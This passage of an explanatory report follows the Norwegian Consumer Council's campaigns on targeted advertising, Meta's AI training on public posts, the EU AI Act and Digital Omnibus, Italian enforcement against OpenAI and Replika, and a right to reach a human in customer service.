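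The advertising industry replies that targeted advertising funds free services, and that people would have to pay for these or go without them if it were banned. The Council countered that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO increased its advertising revenue by up to 79% after switching to contextual advertising, and that The New York Times kept growing its advertising revenue after it stopped showing targeted advertisements to European readers. Both are large, well-known publishers that already attract advertisers. The Council conceded that it did not know whether most publishers could do the same.

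The issue is different for small firms, because they usually buy advertising rather than sell it. A local shop with a small budget cannot afford to show advertisements to people who will never buy. In a large experiment on Meta's platforms, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that losing data from other websites and apps would raise the median cost of winning a customer from about $44 to about $60. The results also suggested that small advertisers would be hurt more. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the design was strong, and NPO's success in selling advertising space does not refute an estimate of what advertisers would pay.

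The Council also cited a YouGov survey. Its *Consumer attitudes to surveillance-based advertising* (2021) describes the survey's method, which used a web panel weighted to match Norway's adult population. Only one in ten respondents were positive about companies collecting personal information about them online, and one in five found advertisements based on that information acceptable. These answers show that people dislike the practice, but not what they would pay to avoid it.

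The EU did not adopt a general ban, but the Digital Services Act of 2022 stops online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiles of minors or profiles built on sensitive data. It leaves most other targeting to the GDPR. The Council has therefore had to keep fighting individual cases, some of which end faster than the one against Grindr. According to the Council, the Norwegian payment app Vipps dropped a plan in 2025 to use customers' purchase histories for advertising after the Council complained to Datatilsynet.

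### Meta's plan to train AI on public posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already tried to use legitimate interest as the legal ground for its advertising. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could not personalise advertisements on that ground without consent, because users would not reasonably expect this, even from a free service. Less than a year later, Meta chose the same ground for AI training.

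In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that from 26 June it would use their posts, photos and captions to train its AI models. To object, users had to fill in a form explaining how this use affected them. In June noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries, and the Council complained to Datatilsynet. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin.

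The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In December 2024 the board said that legitimate interest can be a valid ground for developing AI models, but each case must pass all three steps. It said regulators should consider whether the data was public, what people could expect and whether the developer offered safeguards such as an easy way to opt out. The board did not rule on Meta's plan.

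Meta took this as support and announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. On 22 May, five days before the start, Myrstad wrote that the Council had sent Meta a letter demanding that it stop. The letter objected to the use of data about non-users as well as users. It alleged breaches of the GDPR, consumer law and the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. The Council also advised Norwegians to opt out.

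Meta argued that it has a legitimate interest in building AI that works for Europeans, and that a model cannot learn their dialects, local knowledge and humour without European material. It said it would use only posts and comments that adults had made public and people's questions to its AI assistant, and would exclude private messages between friends. It had notified users, simplified the objection form and promised to honour every objection, including those from 2024. It added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European data.

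The language argument is good enough for the first step of the test. Necessity, the second step, is harder to show. If even a modest share of Meta's European users agreed to let it train on their posts, the company would have plenty of text in the larger languages, though perhaps too little in the smaller ones. The two sides differ most on the third step. Somebody who made a holiday photo public in 2012 expected other people to see it, but could hardly have expected a company to train a generative model on it. Meta can reply that search engines have long copied public posts too. But a search engine can drop a page on request, whereas removing one person's influence from a trained model is very difficult.

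The Irish regulator let the training proceed without formally deciding that it was lawful. In a statement on 21 May 2025, it listed improvements that Meta had made at its request, including clearer notices, a longer notice period and filters on the training data. It also required Meta to report on how well they worked.

Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta in a case brought by a German consumer organisation. On a preliminary assessment, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest that it could not achieve as well by other means. It found that the balance favoured Meta because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. The court also saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, since Meta was not linking one user's data across its services. The ruling was a setback for the Council, whose letter had made much the same allegations.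 But it came from urgent proceedings, so the court did not examine the evidence as it would in a full trial.

In August 2025 Myrstad wrote that Snapchat had also begun training AI on users' public content, with the setting turned on by default, and that the Council thought this probably broke several laws.

### A person in somebody else's photo

Suppose Ingrid has never had a Facebook account. Her friend Jonas posts a public photo of the two of them at a Pride march and names her in the caption. Meta notifies Jonas about the AI training, but Ingrid has no account where Meta could notify her.

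If Jonas objects, Meta should leave out his post. If he does nothing, Meta can use the photo as training data. Ingrid has no account, so she has no setting to change. Opening one and objecting would not solve the problem, because Meta warns in its privacy information that it may still use data about people who appear in somebody else's photo, even if they have objected or don't use its products.

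Ingrid does have a right under the GDPR to object directly to Meta. To use it, she must know that the photo exists, find it and show that she is the person in it, preferably before training starts. She might do better to ask Jonas to delete the photo or show it only to friends.

The photo may also reveal something about Ingrid's sexual orientation. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but Jonas published this photo. The Cologne court held that the ban on using sensitive data applies only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed, borrowing this approach from the law on search engines. That makes large-scale training workable, but it leaves Ingrid responsible for requesting the removal of photos she has never seen. The Council's objection to Meta's plan is strongest here, because the right to opt out is the main safeguard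 and it protects non-users least.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle part of the dispute in legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to weigh people's rights against their own interests, limit the data they use and give everyone an unconditional right to object. A second change would let sensitive data remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep it out and removing it would take disproportionate effort. The developer would then have to keep that data from appearing in the model's output.

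The first change would largely write into law what the European Data Protection Board had already accepted in principle. It would weaken the argument that AI training always needs consent, but a regulator could still find that a particular company had failed the balancing test. The second change would give developers more protection than they have now in cases like Ingrid's.

The Council had publicly opposed the package the day before, based on leaked drafts. With Amnesty International, Save the Children Norway and many academics and technologists, it signed an open letter to the Norwegian government, *Regjeringen må verne om grunnleggende digitale rettigheter* (2025) ("The government must protect fundamental digital rights"). The signatories called the "simplification" a dismantling of basic rights. They urged Norway, which applies the GDPR but has no vote on changing it, to lobby the EU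 against the package.

Another part of the package would narrow the definition of personal data. According to noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), large technology companies have lobbied for wording that would remove online tracking IDs from the GDPR's scope. Under that wording, a company in Xandr's position could argue that an advertising ID and the name of an app were not personal data. The European Parliament and the EU member governments must both approve the changes, and the GDPR proposals were still under discussion in October 2026.

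## Enforcing existing law, the EU AI Act and the transatlantic campaign

The complaints against Grindr and Meta relied on the GDPR, which the EU adopted more than six years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Ghost in the Machine*, the Norwegian Consumer Council called on authorities to start applying other existing laws to generative AI in the same way immediately, while legislators wrote new rules for whatever those laws did not cover.

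### The demands of 2023

If an insurer used a generative model to reject a customer's claim, the Council's principles would let the customer object, demand an explanation and reach a human employee at no extra cost. She could also claim compensation, complain to an authority or go to court, and a consumer organisation could represent her together with others in the same position. If the model had generated false information about her, she could have her personal data deleted from it. The Council noted that consumer law already contained many of these rights, and it wanted companies to build systems that let people use them.

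Deletion is the hardest of these to carry out. OpenAI had introduced a way to request corrections but warned in its privacy policy that it might not be able to make them because of how its models work.

The Council asked authorities to open investigations immediately and to work jointly, perhaps with a coordinator for algorithms, when a case fell under several laws. It said they should be able to impose large fines, recall products and order companies to delete unlawful systems. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but deletion takes away the product. The US Federal Trade Commission had already made companies delete models built on data they had collected unlawfully.

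The proposed new duties would require developers to document their training data, enter their base models in a public register and let independent researchers audit them. Deployers would have to assess the risks before release and drop any use whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. They would also have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and when commercial interests had influenced an answer. For systems that might exploit children or other vulnerable people, the Council suggested that companies might need a regulator's approval first.

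### Where the old laws ran out

Consumer law was the Council's main tool besides the GDPR. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive practices that lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The directive is easy to apply to an unlabelled advertisement in a chatbot's answer, but harder to apply to a companion chatbot's emotional appeals for its user to stay. Buying an upgrade is clearly a transactional decision, but spending another hour in the app counts as one only under European Commission guidelines from 2021, which do not bind the courts.

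Product safety law had a similar weakness because the directive in force in 2023 did not mention software or mental health. The regulation that replaced it in December 2024 covers both. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with material that users post. The Council therefore doubted that the act covered text generated by a chatbot, unless the chatbot was part of a service such as a large search engine.

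The widest gap was in liability for false information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that product liability law did not cover the case because the newspaper was not defective as a physical product. The law would probably not cover the same tip from a chatbot, for the same reason.

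The Commission had proposed two directives that might have helped. A revised Product Liability Directive would cover software, but the consumer would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and could claim only for material damage. Under a separate AI Liability Directive, the consumer would have to show that the company was at fault, for instance by breaking the AI Act. Few people could do that without legal and technical help. The Norwegian Consumer Council wanted companies to be liable without fault and carry the burden of proof.

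### The launch and the letter to Biden

BEUC wrote to European networks of consumer and safety authorities in April 2023, asking them to investigate generative AI. The Council published its report on 20 June, and consumer groups across Europe wrote to their national authorities the same day.

The organisers and the press counted the participants differently. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023) counted the Council and 14 others, while the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights* counted the Council and 15 others. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) referred to groups from 14 European countries, but its footnote lists 14 groups in 13 countries, plus a French group that supported the action with an article. An Associated Press story in The Independent, *Europe, US urged to investigate the type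 of AI* (2023), reported that 13 groups had written to authorities. Part of the difference arises because the Norwegian Consumer Council included the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue itself.

Myrstad said at the launch that many of the problems "can be tackled using the laws we already have". He said the AI Act would matter a great deal, but people were already using the technology, so national authorities had to act in the meantime.

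The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) is a coalition of about 75 European and American consumer groups that presents joint positions to both governments. Myrstad was the European co-chair of its digital policy committee and signed its letter to President Biden with the American co-chair, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In the letter, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (2023) asked Biden to enforce existing laws wherever they applied and to pass new rules to fill the gaps. It called for developers to have duties that outsiders could check, and for the government to bar uses that were clearly harmful or likely to be. TACD also asked that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the EU and the United States coordinated policy, not undermine binding standards once they existed.

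Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly met these requests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration favours light regulation of AI. Myrstad, who now chairs the whole network, can therefore expect little from a letter to the White House. TACD's American members have better prospects at state level. California has just given customers a right to service from a human, although the Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI.

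### What became of the demands in the AI Act

The Council wanted the AI Act to give consumers rights and to put duties on every company in the supply chain. It found the Commission's 2021 draft weak because it imposed few or no duties for systems outside the high-risk categories. The EU member governments proposed extending the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but a provider could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, which the Council feared would lead to "meaningless disclaimers". It preferred the European Parliament's version, which put duties on providers of all foundation models, open or closed, and gave people the right to complain and to take an authority to court if it failed to act.

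The final law came into force in 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists these stages.

| Demand | What EU law now provides | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | Documentation and a public summary of training content; risk assessments for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
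| Ban on manipulation | Ban on manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| Complaints and explanations | Anyone may complain; explanations only for serious decisions involving high-risk systems | Complaints since August 2026, main high-risk rules delayed |
| Disclosure of AI | Chatbots must identify themselves; generated content must carry a machine-readable mark | Since August 2026, with marking by older systems since 2 December |
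| Liability | New product liability rules that cover software | For products sold from 9 December |

The Council came closest to its aim on general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not mentioned. It had warned against voluntary codes, which it expected companies to water down. The Commission now presents a code of practice as a convenient way for developers to comply, but the underlying duties are binding.

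The ban on manipulation is much narrower than the Council wanted. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities first among nine forbidden practices. But a regulator must show that the practice has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely man feel guilty for logging off may keep him online ten minutes longer each night. The harm, if there is any, builds up over months, and the regulator would have to separate it from the loneliness he already felt.

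The AI Act gives consumers a right to complain, and consumer organisations can bring group actions for breaches. The final Act left out Parliament's proposal to let people sue an authority that fails to act. The right to an explanation would help someone refused a loan by a high-risk system, but not someone misled by an ordinary chatbot.

The result on liability is mixed. The revised directive is better for consumers than the draft the Council criticised. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But information is still not a product under its preamble, so the horseradish problem probably remains. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, so victims of false information must rely on national law, which varies by country.

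### The delays and Norway's own law

The Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act moved faster than its changes to the GDPR. The EU published the AI Act changes on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

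A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies are supposed to follow to show compliance weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Starting on time would have meant enforcing requirements before anyone had settled their technical details.

In the open letter of November 2025, *Regjeringen må verne om grunnleggende digitale rettigheter*, the Council and its co-signatories had warned that the package would weaken human rights protection against AI, and they wanted Norway to press for enforcement that deters companies. Their description of the package as a dismantling of rights fits the AI Act changes poorly. The amendments delayed the main high-risk duties but kept them. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and, according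 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. Still, the delayed duties start in December 2027, too late to help a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2026.

Norway is outside the EU and needs its own legislation to apply the Act. Myrstad co-signed Forbrukerrådet's 2025 response to the government's draft. The council welcomed the plan to move quickly but asked for more than the EU minimum. It wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition of passers-by, and above all a ban on its commercial use. The Privacy Commission, on which Myrstad had sat, had recommended the same.

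The rest of the response was mostly about who would supervise the law. A company whose system falls into a high-risk category can decide for itself that the system is not really high-risk. It must register the system and document its reasoning, but it needs no outside approval and is then exempt from the other high-risk duties. Mistakes or bad faith will be discovered only if an authority investigates. The Council therefore asked for supervisors with enough money, full independence from ministers and the power to take their own appeals body to court. It argued that independence would also protect Norway from the suspicion that it was punishing foreign companies for political reasons.

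The Council also wanted central guidance for public bodies. The government was urging them to adopt AI but leaving each to choose its own tools. A small municipality cannot negotiate with Microsoft, but the state could buy on behalf of all public bodies and check suppliers' claims about privacy and safety.

Forbrukerrådet's later open letter *Norge må frigjøre seg fra teknologigigantenes kontroll* (2026) ("Norway must free itself from the tech giants' control") is entirely about dependence on large suppliers and does not mention AI. It was sent to the prime minister and two other ministers in February. In it, more than 20 organisations, including the trade union confederation LO, asked that public bodies consider open-source software when making purchases, and that digital services be easier for consumers to repair, change and leave. They also repeated the request for better-funded supervisory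 authorities.

### The case against more rules

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act over-regulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only provided more time. On this view, the delay amounts to an admission that the law was unworkable, and companies will face the same problem in 2027.

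The most concrete objection is cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk system. The upper figure is about 8% of a start-up's annual budget of €500,000, but negligible for Google. Heavy rules can thus strengthen the companies whose power the Council most wants to reduce. The audits, registers, supply-chain reports and energy accounts on the Council's own list would raise costs further.

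The laws also overlap. A chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice may concern the data protection, consumer, product safety and AI authorities at once, and a small developer must satisfy each of them. Detailed rules also go out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and when ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, the draft did not clearly cover it.

There is also evidence that the GDPR reduced innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of these apps may have depended on the data collection the law was meant to curb, but the researchers concluded that consumers had lost useful products too.

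These objections are stronger against some of the Council's requests than others. The cost estimate applies to high-risk systems, which most consumer chatbots are not. For those chatbots, the providers' main duty under the Act is to tell users they are dealing with an AI, which costs very little. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the Omnibus also simplified the duties of smaller organisations. Some small Norwegian technology firms signed the Council's open letters, presumably because they would rather compete with large companies that have to follow the law.

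The point about ageing supports the Council's first demand, because general laws against deception and the misuse of personal data did not need rewriting when ChatGPT appeared. The objections are much stronger against the Council's long list of new duties, whose costs it did not estimate.

### Two tests in Italy

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. The authority doubted that the company had any legal ground for training on their data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, a clearer notice, a form for objecting to training and a way to ask for deletion.

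No new law could have produced these changes in four weeks, but the Council called them "quick fixes". The model itself did not change, and the right to object had the same weakness as in Meta's case. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal ground. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the April 2023 changes are better evidence than the fine of what enforcement can achieve.

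The order also briefly disrupted work in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. More people also used tools that disguise their location, which made the block easy to get around.

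Replika is a less encouraging case. In February 2023 the authority stopped the app from using Italians' data, with the distressing results for users described earlier. In 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for using people's data without a valid legal ground and for having no working age check. It also found that the age check Luka had since introduced was inadequate. Two years of enforcement had changed the product but had not solved the problem that made the case urgent, children's access to it.

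The Italian cases support the Council's claim that authorities did not have to wait for the AI Act. They also show why the Council kept asking for money and technical staff for those authorities, which can stop a service quickly but need far longer to check whether the repaired version complies.

### The right to reach a human

One of the 2023 demands has since become a separate campaign. On 30 November 2026 the Council published *Jeg vil snakke med et menneske* ("I want to talk to a human") and called for a legal right to reach a human customer service agent. Kaldestad (2026) reports in *Forbrukerrådet vil lovfeste retten til å snakke med et menneske* that only 4% of consumers want to contact a company by chatbot, while 57% of the companies in the Council's sample offer one.

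The two figures measure different things, so the contrast between them is less stark than it looks. A company that offers a chatbot may also answer the telephone, and someone who prefers to call may not mind a chatbot for a simple question. The harm arises when the chatbot keeps customers from reaching a person. Other findings come closer to measuring this harm. Some 52% said it was often hard to get help when something went wrong, and 22% of those who met obstacles gave up. The average complaint took 4.6 hours. These figures cover customer service in general, though, so chatbots are only part of the explanation.

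A Dutch poll of more than 10,000 people by the consumer organisation Consumentenbond provides more direct evidence. Seven in ten of those who had used a chatbot got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). The respondents belonged to Consumentenbond's own panel, so they may be more critical than most customers.

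The Council's director, Mette Fossum, said poor service moves costs from companies to consumers. The Council also wants contact details that are easy to find, rules that limit chatbots to a supporting role, and stronger incentives for companies to settle justified claims themselves. Companies can answer that staff are expensive and that customers will pay for them through higher prices. Gudbrandsdal Energi, a Norwegian power company, adopted a chatbot early and then dropped it. Its managing director said many problems are solved faster when a customer talks to a person who can take responsibility. The company's experience shows that dropping a chatbot is not always a sacrifice, though it does not settle the matter for a bank with millions of customers.

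The Dutch data protection authority, too, holds that organisations using chatbots must always offer a human alternative, as SpaceDaily reported. New EU rules will let shoppers ask for one, according to Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. California's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also limits the wait. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that a company must connect the customer within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day. Without a time limit, a company could comply by assigning one employee to a very long queue.
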